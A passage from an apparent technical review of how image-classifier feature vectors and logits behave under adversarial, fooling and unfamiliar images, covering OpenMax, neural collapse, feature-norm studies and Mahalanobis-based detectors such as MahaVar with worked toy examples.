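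They expect a different outcome if the changes turn the hammerhead into a great white. The two sharks are related to nearly the same classes, so most of the altered image's scores would already fit a great white. The MAV doesn't capture such fine differences, so their method would not detect the change.

Suppose that an attack on the invented classifier pushes the hammerhead photograph towards a distant class, baseball. It adds only a strong stitching signal, so that h = (2, 1, 4, 1). The logits for hammerhead, great white and baseball are now 8, 4 and 9, and the network classifies the photograph as a baseball with a probability of 0.73. A real baseball with h = (0, 0, 3, 0) has logits of 0, 0 and 9. The baseball logit is the same in both cases, but the high shark logits show that the photograph is unusual. A stronger attack could eliminate this difference by also removing the body, water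 and head features.

Bendale and Boult's evidence is one adversarial image. They chose not to run a larger experiment because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they picked. With random pairs, the classes would mostly be far apart and the adversarial images easy to detect, while images made from the closest pairs would mostly go undetected.

### Where the wrong answers land

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which wrong classes networks assign to adversarial images. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks, including two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They altered the photographs to fool one network and kept the 289,244 adversarial images that another network also misclassified.

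In 71% of these cases, the wrong answer was already among the second network's five most likely classes for the unaltered photograph. The wrong answers also tended to stay within the same WordNet group. The last column below shows how often this would happen if wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

| Group | Classes | Wrong answers in the same group | Expected from an even spread |
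|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Aquatic vertebrates | 16 | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Felines and aquatic vertebrates exceed their expected shares the most, at about 43 and 30 times those shares, while mechanisms barely exceed theirs. This fits the weaker link between meaning and appearance for things that people define by function.

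The figures describe only images that carried over from one network to another. On the network under attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class, which can be completely unrelated to the right one, such as a library instead of a lion. The second network seems to fall back on classes it already scored highly, as it might for any damaged photograph, and usually doesn't choose the attacker's class. Ozbulak and colleagues call many of these errors plausible misclassifications and question whether they should count as successful attacks. They didn't compare the attacks with ordinary noise or blur, so it's unclear how much of the pattern is specific to adversarial changes. One of their two attacks could also change each colour value by up to 15% of its range, nearly five times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

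If Bendale and Boult are right about neighbouring classes, many of these carried-over errors would be hard to recognise from the logit vector, because the original and wrong classes have similar patterns.

### Leaps between class means

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tracked how an attack changes the feature vector. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 until neural collapse set in, then altered the training images so that the networks misclassified all of them. These adversarial changes destroyed the collapsed clusters, while random noise of similar strength hardly disturbed them. The average feature vectors of the adversarial images, grouped by true class, no longer formed a regular arrangement.

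Su and colleagues grouped the altered images by the class that the network assigned to them. The average vector of each group pointed in almost the same direction as the ordinary mean of that class, although the lengths varied. The attack moved the vectors from one class mean to near another, although an attack that only pushes an image away from its correct class could have left it between the clusters.

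These groups mixed images from several original classes, so traces of those classes could have cancelled out in the averages. Su and colleagues reduced this problem in a second test by turning every image of the first class into the second, every image of the second into the third, and so on. Each group then came from a single original class, and its mean still pointed close to the new class's mean. Individual vectors remained more scattered than those of real images.

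This seems to conflict with the hammerhead that keeps a recognisable pattern when classified as a "scuba diver", but the conditions differ. Unlike a collapsed network, AlexNet has patterns of related classes that an altered image can violate. The attacks may also have differed in strength. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves more of the original vector intact than one that continues. Su and colleagues also report averages over many images, whereas the hammerhead is a single case.

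Most of the change builds up in the later layers of the network. Su and colleagues classified altered images by the nearest class mean at each layer. In early layers this simple method was right about 40% of the time, even though the whole network was always wrong, so the original class is still partly recognisable there.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, which uses altered images as training examples, makes the feature vector more stable. In Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the class means of the altered training images lined up almost exactly with those of the ordinary ones. The altered images were more spread out around their means but stayed with the correct class. Collapse isn't necessary for robustness, because TRADES, another training method that produces robust networks, led to about ten times less collapse by the same measures. These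 results all concern training images. On test images, Su and colleagues found less collapse after robust training than after ordinary training.

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far attacks move the feature vector in 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits. To compare networks whose vectors differ in scale, they divided the average movement by the typical distance between the vectors of two unaltered images. In all 45 comparisons, the vectors of adversarially trained networks moved no farther than those of ordinary networks.

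Smaller movements didn't always go with better accuracy. The researchers trained networks against three kinds of attack. The kind that lost the least accuracy when facing its own attack had the largest average movement of the three across all attacks, at medium and higher strengths. This is partly because its own attack was weak. At the same nominal strength, that attack cost an ordinary network 5.5 percentage points of accuracy, while another cost it 23.2 points. When all the networks faced the same strong attack, the two measures agreed:

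| Training | Movement of the vector | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.414 | 85.6 points |
| Against the weaker attack | 0.300 | 72.1 points |
| Against the attack used in this test | 0.206 | 32.6 points |

Ismalej and colleagues calculated these movements from a three-dimensional map rather than from the 64 original features. The mapping method links each altered image to its original, which may make the movements look smaller than they are. The networks are also far simpler than an ImageNet classifier.

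Robust networks are also harder to fool with meaningless images. Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those more resistant to attacks tended to have a lower participation ratio for images confidently assigned to a class. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones, still far above the roughly 10 for real images. In one of the most robust networks, deer, dog and horse had the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140. Adjusting noise until the network confidently assigned it to one of these classes sometimes produced a recognisable animal.

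## What do the vectors of unfamiliar images look like?

Many networks give unfamiliar images shorter feature vectors than known images, though some ImageNet networks give them longer ones. The vectors of unfamiliar images may also combine features that don't occur together in any known class. But new classes that closely resemble known ones can produce almost the same vectors as those classes.

### Rocks and an unknown fish

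The fourth strip for each class in the OpenMax figure comes from a photograph of something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AlexNet classifies a picture of rocks as a baseball and a fish from an unknown class as a hammerhead. In many of these strips, the green columns form a different pattern from the MAV's, so the image raises the scores of a different set of classes.

Bendale and Boult report that the vector of an unfamiliar image is often far from the MAV of the highest-scoring class. Sometimes it is close to the usual pattern but weak overall. They expect this when the unknown class, such as another kind of shark, is closely related to a known one, or when the object is too small in the picture for the network to distinguish well.

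The invented classifier can produce both cases. Suppose the unknown fish has a faint shark-like body and a slightly widened head, while the rocks have rounded shapes that activate the body feature and cracks that activate the stitching feature:

| Photograph | Feature vector | Hammerhead logit | Great white logit | Baseball logit | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 8 | 4 | −3 | 0.98 |
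| Unknown fish | (1, 1, 0, 0.25) | 3.75 | 2.75 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Rocks | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.91 |

The fish's logits have the same order as the hammerhead's. The cosine similarity between the two logit vectors is 0.98, but the fish's vector is only about half as long. The classifier is more confident about the rocks than about the fish, but the rocks' pattern is stranger, because the real baseball in the earlier example scored 0 for both sharks.

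The fish's probability is lower partly because its feature vector is shorter. Shrinking the hammerhead's vector to the same length would reduce its probability from 0.98 to 0.91. The rest of the drop comes from the fish's weak head feature, which leaves the great white only one point behind.

### Comparing images with a class blueprint

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured how consistent the feature vectors of known and unfamiliar concepts are. They used two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, and 100 randomly chosen images of each concept. For each concept, they averaged the feature vectors and divided the result by the sum of its entries. This "blueprint", Q, shows what share of the total activation each feature usually contributes. They turned the feature vector of a single image into shares,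 P, in the same way and compared the two using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ / Qₖ)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and large if the image activates features that are usually almost inactive for that concept. Since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, the researchers averaged them when comparing two blueprints.

A blueprint made from the invented hammerhead photograph alone would be (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25). The unknown fish has shares of (0.44, 0.44, 0, 0.11), so its divergence from that blueprint is 0.11. A hammerhead photograph with every feature at half strength would have a divergence of 0, because dividing by the sum removes the overall strength. The method can therefore detect an unusual mixture of features but not a weak vector.

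Images of cats, dogs and cars were closest to the blueprints of their own classes in both networks. The cat and dog blueprints were the most similar pair, and the cat and car blueprints were the least similar. Cats were also closer to dogs than to cars by both Euclidean and cosine distance.

The researchers then tested two concepts that are not ImageNet classes: microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns. Images of these concepts diverged much more from their own blueprints than cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. The networks also gave them many unrelated labels:

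| Concept | Share with the most common label, ResNet-50 | Share with the most common label, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoli | 22% | 14% |
| Microscope images | 15% | 12% |

The five most common labels covered 37 to 63% of the images of each unfamiliar concept, compared with 89 to 99% for cats, dogs and cars. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Ponde and colleagues merged cat breeds, dog breeds and car types into single labels before counting.

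Unfamiliarity is one possible explanation for the scattered vectors. Another is that rangoli designs vary more in appearance than cats do, in which case their vectors might scatter even in a network trained to recognise them. Comparing networks trained with and without a rangoli class would separate the two effects.

Changes within a concept increased divergence in some cases but not others. Ponde and colleagues made a blueprint from photographs of Indian roads, and photographs of Turkish roads consistently diverged from it more than other photographs of Indian roads did. But when they made a blueprint from sleeping cats, standing cats diverged from it no more than other sleeping cats did. They suggest that ImageNet training does little to make a network separate poses, whereas roads in the two countries differ in vegetation, vehicles and markings, which the network may already have features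 for.

However, the road photographs came from two datasets, while all the cat images came from one, so differences in cameras or image quality could account for part of the gap between the countries. The samples are also small, and Ponde and colleagues describe their findings as "indicative rather than conclusive".

### Are the vectors shorter?

Several experiments have found shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) point out that images of the four new classes had much shorter vectors than images of the six known ones. They ran a similar experiment and found that images of known classes had, on average, about ten features with a value of at least 1, while images of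 new classes had about six.

Training gives a reason to expect unfamiliar images to have shorter feature vectors. If the final layer has no biases, lengthening the vector of a correctly classified image raises the network's confidence and lowers the loss. Training therefore tends to lengthen the vectors of training images, but it doesn't directly do this for images the network never sees. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives a similar explanation, but warns that fooling and adversarial images can also activate a network's features strongly, so unfamiliar images don't necessarily have short vectors.

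Recent evidence is mixed. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly CIFAR-10 images and photographs of textures activated the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images produced stronger activations, and the gap was wider for the maximum of each feature map than for its average. Global average pooling therefore hides part of the difference, since a strong response in one place can have the same average as a weak response everywhere.

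Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found the reverse in a range of ImageNet networks. Photographs from NINCO, a collection that excludes ImageNet's classes, tended to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs. Random noise and single-colour images often had short ones. Müller and Hein note that the earlier findings came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

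They also found that vector length varies greatly among known images. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, both the average length per class and the lengths within a class varied much more than a simple statistical model predicted. A length that is short for one class may therefore be normal for another. When they halved the length of every unfamiliar vector in this network, a common distance-based test accepted all of them as familiar. In such a network, a short vector can make an image look more familiar to the test instead of less.

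The distribution of individual feature values also depends on the network. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plots these values for ImageNet images and unfamiliar ones. In ResNet-50, the values for known images resembled the positive half of a bell curve. Those for unfamiliar images had a sharper peak at zero and a longer tail, with more features near zero and a few unusually strong. In MobileNetV2, both kinds of image had the sharply peaked shape, and in the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both resembled a bell curve.

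These studies differ in their networks, training and test images, so they can't show which of these determines a vector's length. Noise, plain colours and textures lack most of the parts of familiar objects, which may explain why they often produce weak features. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal can contain many such parts, so there is no obvious reason for its vector to be short.

### Missing features or new ones?

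Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis" is about a simple test that treats an image as unfamiliar if its highest logit is low. They propose that the test works mainly because unfamiliar images lack features the network has learned, rather than because they contain new ones. For example, the logit for "shark" falls when features such as body and water are missing. The network can't respond to the stripes of an unknown fish if it has no feature for stripes.

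To check this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, and tested it on images of seven new kinds, including cats and buses. They first needed to know which features respond to objects rather than backgrounds. For every known image i, they blurred the object, leaving the background sharp, and recorded how much each feature j changed. The average change for class k was

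OO(j, k) = average of (hᵢⱼ − h̃ᵢⱼ) over the images of class k

where h̃ᵢⱼ is the value after blurring. A feature with a score above 0.02 counted as a "presence" feature, because it was stronger when the object was visible. One with a score below −0.02 counted as an "absence" feature. They also sorted the features by the sign of their weight in the class template.

Next, they compared each new image with the known images of the class it resembled most. The new image with the lowest top logit shows how the calculation works:

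| Kind of feature | Weight in the template | Points by which it lowered the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | positive | 6.23 |
| Absence | negative | 1.11 |
| Presence | negative | 0.13 |
| Absence | positive | 0.05 |

About 83% of the drop came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the class score. This is an extreme case, but the same kind of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit across the 857 new images. Some new images activated these features more than the average known image did, and their logits were correspondingly high.

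The blurring test leaves the object's outline visible, so features that respond only to the outline would wrongly seem unrelated to the object.

The hypothesis also predicts that a known object will look unfamiliar when its features are hidden. Blurring the objects in known images made them harder to tell from new ones, and the AUROC of the top logit fell from 0.67 to 0.54. By the same reasoning, a picture that contains both a known and an unknown object should look familiar, since the known object activates all its usual features.

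Dietterich and Guyer's second prediction has held up less well. They expected the highest logit to detect unfamiliar images better than the distance from the nearest class mean, because a logit gives most weight to the features relevant to its class. It did in all five of their comparisons. But in the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested, the distance did better on average, especially after they scaled all feature vectors to the same length. This shows that the feature vector can contain evidence of unfamiliarity that the highest logit doesn't reflect, such as an unusual combination of features, but it doesn't refute the explanation of why the highest logit drops.

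Long vectors are also compatible with the hypothesis. A feature vector can be long because of features that have little weight in any one template, and in that case the highest logit will still be low.

### Drift towards a constant answer

As a feature vector h shrinks towards zero, so does Wh, and v = Wh + b approaches the biases b. The class probabilities therefore approach the same values for every image. In the invented classifier, which has no biases, those values are one third for each class. Halving the length of the hammerhead photograph's vector lowers the highest probability from 0.98 to 0.88, and shrinking it to a tenth of its original length lowers it to 0.50.

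Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found such a drift in networks trained on eight datasets. They call the end point the optimal constant solution, which is the answer that minimises the average training loss if the network must ignore its input:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, f* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training images. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is 0.1% each.

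They measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two sets were to separate, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to f*.

They traced the drift through networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using rotated or noisy images. In the later layers, the product of the weights and the incoming vector shrank as the images became less familiar, partly because more of the vector pointed in directions that contribute little to the product. When they replaced the vector at a late layer with zeros, the remaining biases produced an answer close to f*. They saw the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when they tested it on sketches and artistic renditions.

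Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number along with their own uncertainty, and found that the predicted uncertainty increased on strange inputs, as f* requires. This rules out the simpler explanation that strange inputs just make all the outputs smaller. Classifiers can't easily separate the two explanations, because smaller logits also make the probabilities more even.

Most of these images show known classes in an altered form, such as a sketch of a familiar animal, so the results are weaker evidence about clear photographs of unknown animals. The NINCO photographs tend to have longer feature vectors than known images, which suggests that the mechanism may not apply to such photographs. The scattered labels for rangoli are consistent with a drift towards equal probabilities, because small differences would then decide which class has the highest probability. But Ponde and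 colleagues counted only the top labels, and a confident network could produce the same scatter.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits made the vectors longer and moved the predictions further from f*. In a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces shortened the vectors, but adding speckled noise lengthened them and raised the predicted ages. The researchers suspect the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Unfamiliar images can therefore produce strong responses if they contain something the network uses. The nearly empty fooling images of Gupta and colleagues (2025) are a more extreme case, although a search had selected them for high confidence.

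### Unseen sharks and textures

Whether an unfamiliar image produces an unusual vector depends heavily on what the image shows. For ImageNet networks, Hassan and colleagues follow the common practice of dividing test images into far and near sets. The far sets include textures and scenes, while the near sets include NINCO and SSB-Hard, whose classes are closer to ImageNet's. For CIFAR-10 networks, CIFAR-100 is a near set and photographs of house numbers are a far set.

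Vaze and colleagues made the division more systematic by selecting two sets of 1,000 new classes from a larger version of ImageNet, one closer in meaning to the 1,000 training classes than the other. The closer classes were harder to recognise as new. For example, when Dietterich and Guyer used the highest logit of a ResNet-34 to detect new classes, the AUROC was 0.73 for the closer set and 0.82 for the other.

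Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, used biological classification to rank new species in seven steps by their distance from the known ones. They trained their networks from scratch on 745 bird species, because pretraining on ImageNet might have included some of the "new" animals. A new species in a known genus is one step away, a bird from an unknown order is four, and living things other than birds are five to seven.

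They call the problem with close relatives the "familiarity trap" because the network classifies the new species as a similar known one with high confidence. In most other uses of a trained network, similarity to the training classes is an advantage. A network trained on many birds can learn a new bird more easily than a new vehicle because it already has useful features, but those features also make the new bird hard to reject as unfamiliar.

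Suppose the invented classifier receives a photograph of a tiger shark. It has a shark's body and swims in open water, so it activates the features that hammerheads and great whites share. It differs from a great white mainly in its stripes, which none of the four features detects. Photographs of the two sharks could therefore produce identical feature vectors, which no calculation could tell apart. A texture has neither a body nor water, so its vector is much less likely to match a shark's.

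The scores for related classes don't help in this case either, because a tiger shark raises the same ones as a great white. Bendale and Boult therefore expect their method to miss some unknown sharks. The same problem arose in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the vectors of dogs overlapped with those of cats.

If shared features cause the trap, a network with fewer of them should fall into it less often. Lang and colleagues tested this by training networks to name species while making the genus, family and other broad groups harder to read from the feature vector. This improved the AUROC by up to a relative 2% for new species close to the known ones. The small gain supports the explanation, but most of the difficulty remained. Removing shared features doesn't add the ones the network lacks, such as a feature for stripes.

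Training on more classes can supply some of the missing features. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others, then tested both on ten further classes. The second network was much better at telling the new classes from the original ten, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.76. Many of its features were more specialised, responding to fewer of the known images. Images from the new classes still activated fewer features than images from the known ones.

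## Can the activation pattern reveal that an image does not belong?

The activation pattern can often reveal that an image doesn't belong, mainly when the image is very different from the known classes. Images from new classes that resemble known ones still tend to go undetected, as do images made to imitate a known pattern.

Detection also tests whether the pattern contains useful information beyond the network's confidence. The simplest detector rejects an image if its highest softmax probability is low. This reduces a thousand scores to one number, so the detector can't tell whether an image classified as "hammerhead" also scored high for other sharks. If a detector that uses the other scores does better, those scores must carry information about whether the image belongs.

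### OpenMax step by step

OpenMax replaces the softmax function of a network that has already been trained. Its first two steps use the training images, and the rest apply to each new image:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. This gives the class's MAV.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the MAV, and fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances.
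3. Take the classes with the highest logits for the new image, and measure its distance to each of their MAVs. The class's curve turns this distance into an outlier probability.
4. Reduce each of these logits in proportion to its outlier probability.
5. Add up the amounts removed and use the total as the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
6. Apply softmax to all the logits. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

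The Weibull curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. It suits this task because the goal is to find the edge of a class rather than its typical member. Bendale and Boult fit a separate curve to each class because some classes are more spread out than others. For one class in the data released with their code, AlexNet classified 1,224 of 1,300 training images correctly, and the 20 of those farthest from the MAV determine the curve.

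For a distance d, the outlier probability is

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

The shift τ sets where the curve starts, the scale λ how far it stretches, and the shape κ how steeply it rises. With no shift, the probability is 0.63 at a distance of λ. The revised logits are

v̂ᵢ = vᵢ(1 − rᵢF(dᵢ)) and v̂_unknown = Σ vᵢrᵢF(dᵢ)

where rᵢ is a weight that falls with the class's rank. Bendale and Boult revise the ten highest logits, with weights of 0.9 for the first, 0.8 for the second and so on down to zero for the tenth. For AlexNet, they do this separately for each of the ten crops and average the resulting probabilities.

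The method assumes that the logits it revises are positive. Shrinking a negative logit towards zero would raise it, making the class more likely. This should rarely matter when the method revises the ten highest of a thousand logits, but it would matter in a classifier with very few classes.

Doubling the logits of a hammerhead image makes softmax more confident, however far the result is from any training image. Bendale and Boult call the danger of labelling such distant points "open space risk". OpenMax limits this risk because its outlier probability approaches 1 as the distance grows, so most of the top class's score eventually goes to "unknown".

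### Three strange images

The fooling image that activates only the hammer-shaped head has logits of 9 for the hammerhead, −3 for the great white and 0 for the baseball. Suppose that the hammerhead's MAV is (8, 4, −3), the logit vector of the photograph in the first example. The distance between the two is

√((9 − 8)² + (−3 − 4)² + (0 + 3)²) = √59 = 7.68

Most of the distance of 7.68 comes from the missing great white score. Under a Weibull distribution with no shift, a scale of 4 and a shape of 2, the outlier probability is 1 − exp(−(7.68/4)²) = 0.975. If OpenMax revises only the top score, with full weight, the hammerhead's logit falls from 9 to 0.23 and "unknown" gets the other 8.77. Softmax gave the hammerhead a probability of 0.9999 before this revision, and gives "unknown" 0.9996 after it.

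The same calculation works for the rocks and the unknown fish from the previous section, using (0, 0, 9) as the baseball's MAV and the same curve for both classes:

| Image | Top class | Distance to its MAV | Outlier probability | Revised top logit | "Unknown" logit | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | Hammerhead | 7.68 | 0.975 | 0.23 | 8.77 | Unknown (0.9996) |
| Rocks | Baseball | 4.90 | 0.777 | 1.12 | 3.88 | Unknown (0.73) |
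| Unknown fish | Hammerhead | 4.54 | 0.724 | 1.03 | 2.72 | Great white (0.46) |

The fish is not rejected because its great white logit of 2.75 is unchanged and now slightly exceeds the logit for "unknown". Bendale and Boult observed the same effect in AlexNet, where partly rejecting the leading class sometimes raised the probability of a lower-ranked one. Revising several of the top classes makes this less likely, as does the final threshold, which would reject the fish if set above 0.46.

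The fish and the rocks are also at similar distances from their MAVs, the rocks because they have the wrong pattern and the fish because it has nearly the right pattern at half the strength. Euclidean distance combines differences in pattern and strength, so a rejection by OpenMax doesn't prove that the related classes had unusual scores.

### An error in the printed formula

The formula printed in the OpenMax paper has exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) in place of F(d), omitting the initial "1 −". This expression decreases with distance, so in the example above it would remove the whole score of an image that matched the MAV exactly but only 2.5% of the fooling image's score.

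The paper's text specifies the cumulative Weibull probability, which rises with distance, and the method makes sense only with that version. The paper's proof that OpenMax limits open space risk also starts from a probability that rises with distance, but its conclusion that the share removed from the score then falls is wrong.

Software that builds on OpenMax points to the rising version too. Bendale and Boult's released code uses a package, described in *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, that fits the curves and calculates "w-scores" for detecting outliers. *OpenClinicalAI* (2021), which adapts OpenMax to medical diagnosis, uses this w-score where the printed formula has the exponential. But *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) repeats the error, leaving out the "1 −" but labeling the result the cumulative function.

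### The original test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on an AlexNet that classified about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They used all 50,000 validation images, 15,000 photographs from about 360 categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 fooling images.

OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more correctly than the unmodified network, a gain of 12.3 points. The unmodified network can't reject anything, so it got all 30,000 unfamiliar and fooling images wrong. Adding a threshold to softmax provided about two thirds of the 12.3-point gain.

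The remaining 4.3 points are evidence that the other logits help, but they don't measure how well OpenMax detects unfamiliar photographs. Half of the images it was supposed to reject were fooling images, and Bendale and Boult report that it rejected these much more reliably than photographs of new classes. The fooling images were also made to raise a softmax probability, not to get past OpenMax.

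Fitting the curves to more than 20 distances per class made OpenMax better at rejecting fooling images and new classes, but it then rejected too many ordinary photographs. Even with 20, it made some mistakes that softmax did not. It rejected a photograph of a gyromitra (a kind of mushroom) that softmax had classified correctly with a probability of 0.999. It also labeled an image "ambulance" that softmax had correctly labeled "police van".

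Some rejections of known classes were more useful. One photograph labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also showed a jeep. The image didn't match the agama's MAV, and the highest-scoring class was the jeep, with a probability of only 0.26. When Bendale and Boult cropped the lizard and the jeep separately, each crop matched its own class. They found that OpenMax often rejected pictures containing several objects, which the network also tended to misclassify. An unusual pattern can therefore occur because a picture contains more than one familiar object, even if nothing in it is unfamiliar.

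### Streetcars and imitated patterns

OpenMax is weakest on new classes that closely resemble known ones. It classified a photograph of a subway train, which was not among the 1,000 classes, as a streetcar. It gave this wrong label a probability of 0.64, higher than the 0.52 from softmax. Bendale and Boult consider such errors inevitable when a new class differs from a known one mostly in name.

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) measured this weakness on ResNet-50 networks. They adapted OpenMax to use feature vectors instead of logits, with distances based on cosine similarity. One test used all of ImageNet's dog classes as the known classes and dissimilar things, such as vehicles, devices and food, as the unknown ones. The other used a smaller group of dog classes as the known classes and other four-legged animals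 as the unknown ones.

They compared OpenMax with thresholds on the highest softmax probability and on the highest logit. The "correct" columns show how many known images each method accepts and classifies correctly when set to accept only 1% of unknown images.

| Score | AUROC, distant classes | Correct, distant classes | AUROC, similar classes | Correct, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.881 | 31.9% | 0.773 | 18.9% |
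| Highest logit | 0.969 | 50.3% | 0.852 | 28.0% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 55.4% | 0.759 | 17.3% |

OpenMax was much better than softmax for distant classes but slightly worse for similar ones. At this strict setting, it was also better than the highest logit for distant classes.

The ranking also depends on the measure. The highest logit has the best AUROC for distant classes but isn't the best at the strict setting. Bisgin and colleagues advise against AUROC because it ignores whether the system classifies known images correctly, and because applications usually need a low rate of false acceptances.

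These results also cast some doubt on the theory behind the Weibull curve. In both tests, OpenMax worked best with each curve fitted to the 1,000 largest distances, rather than the 20 that suited AlexNet. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so a curve fitted to 1,000 distances describes most of the class, not just its extremes.

Images designed to fool OpenMax can also defeat it. Bendale and Boult argued that OpenMax would be harder to fool than softmax, because an image would need suitable scores for the other 999 classes as well as a high score for one. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Adversarial Robustness*. OpenMax was harder to fool than softmax when the images targeted only one class's score, but just as vulnerable when they were made to match a class's MAV. The changes to the photographs were no easier to notice. A normal pattern is therefore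 evidence that an image belongs only if nobody has deliberately produced that pattern.

### From logits to feature geometry

Later detectors mostly examine the feature vector, which can contain information that the logits lose. Yoshihashi and colleagues argued that training makes the logits useful for identifying the class, but not for judging whether the image plausibly belongs to it. They trained networks to reconstruct the image as well as classify it, and included the information used for reconstruction in OpenMax's distance calculation. Their method outperformed earlier ones on most of the combinations of known and unknown data they tried.

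Other researchers looked for useful structure in ordinary classifiers without retraining them. In 2023, Liu and Qin proposed a detector based on neural collapse, in which feature vectors line up with their class's template. The detector measures the angle between an image's centred feature vector and the template of the predicted class. This angle should be small if the image belongs. The detector also filters images by the length of their feature vectors.

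In the invented classifier, the cosine similarity with the predicted class's template, without centring, is 0.87 for the hammerhead photograph, 0.80 for the fooling image, 0.70 for the unknown fish and 0.67 for the rocks. The order is right, but the fooling image scores close to the photograph because its only active feature has the largest weight in the hammerhead template.

The Mahalanobis distance instead compares a feature vector with each class mean and takes into account how the features normally vary:

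d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's feature vector to a class mean uses Σ_W, the within-class covariance pooled over all classes. Suppose two independent features have within-class variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance in the first feature, but 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second, where known images rarely deviate that much. The usual detector rejects an image if even the nearest class is too far away. Müller and Hein's version first scales every feature vector to length 1, so that differences in length don't distort the comparison.

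### What MahaVar adds

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes, not only the nearest. They noticed that a known image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas the distances from an unfamiliar image are more even. Their score adds the variance of the distances:

S = −min_c d_c + α Var_c(d_c)

A higher score means the image looks more familiar, and α sets how much the variance counts. Suppose there are four classes, and two images have distances to them of (6, 10, 10, 10) and (6, 7, 7, 7). The nearest class is equally far in both cases, but the variances are 3 and 0.19, so the first image gets the higher score.

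Kim and Yoon use neural collapse to explain the difference. If the means of C classes are all a distance K apart, an image exactly at its own class mean has a squared distance of zero to that class and K² to each of the others. The variance of these values is

K⁴(C − 1)/C²

An image equally far from every class mean has a variance of zero. Kim and Yoon also prove a result for incomplete collapse, in which known images may lie some distance from their class mean. An unfamiliar image still has a lower variance than known images if its feature vector is close enough to perpendicular to every class mean. This guarantee doesn't cover an unknown shark whose vector points towards the great white's mean.

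A stronger result covers all unfamiliar images, but it requires the variation within each known class to lie entirely in the directions spanned by the class means. Kim and Yoon describe this as an idealised limit. They tested the weaker condition that known images have, on average, a larger share of their feature vector in those directions than unfamiliar images do. It held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes.

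Most ordinary ImageNet classifiers remain far from collapse, so the theory explains why the method might work but does not prove that it will. The results partly match its predictions. Adding the variance raised the average AUROC by about 1.2 points in ResNet-50 and in Swin-B, a vision transformer, but by only 0.3 points in ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few to space 1,000 class means equally.

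The variance is also weak evidence on its own, with an AUROC of 59.9%. Most of MahaVar's advantage over the original Mahalanobis detector comes from scaling the vectors:

| Detector | Average AUROC on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.2% |
| With variance | 86.8% |
| With vectors scaled to length 1 | 87.8% |
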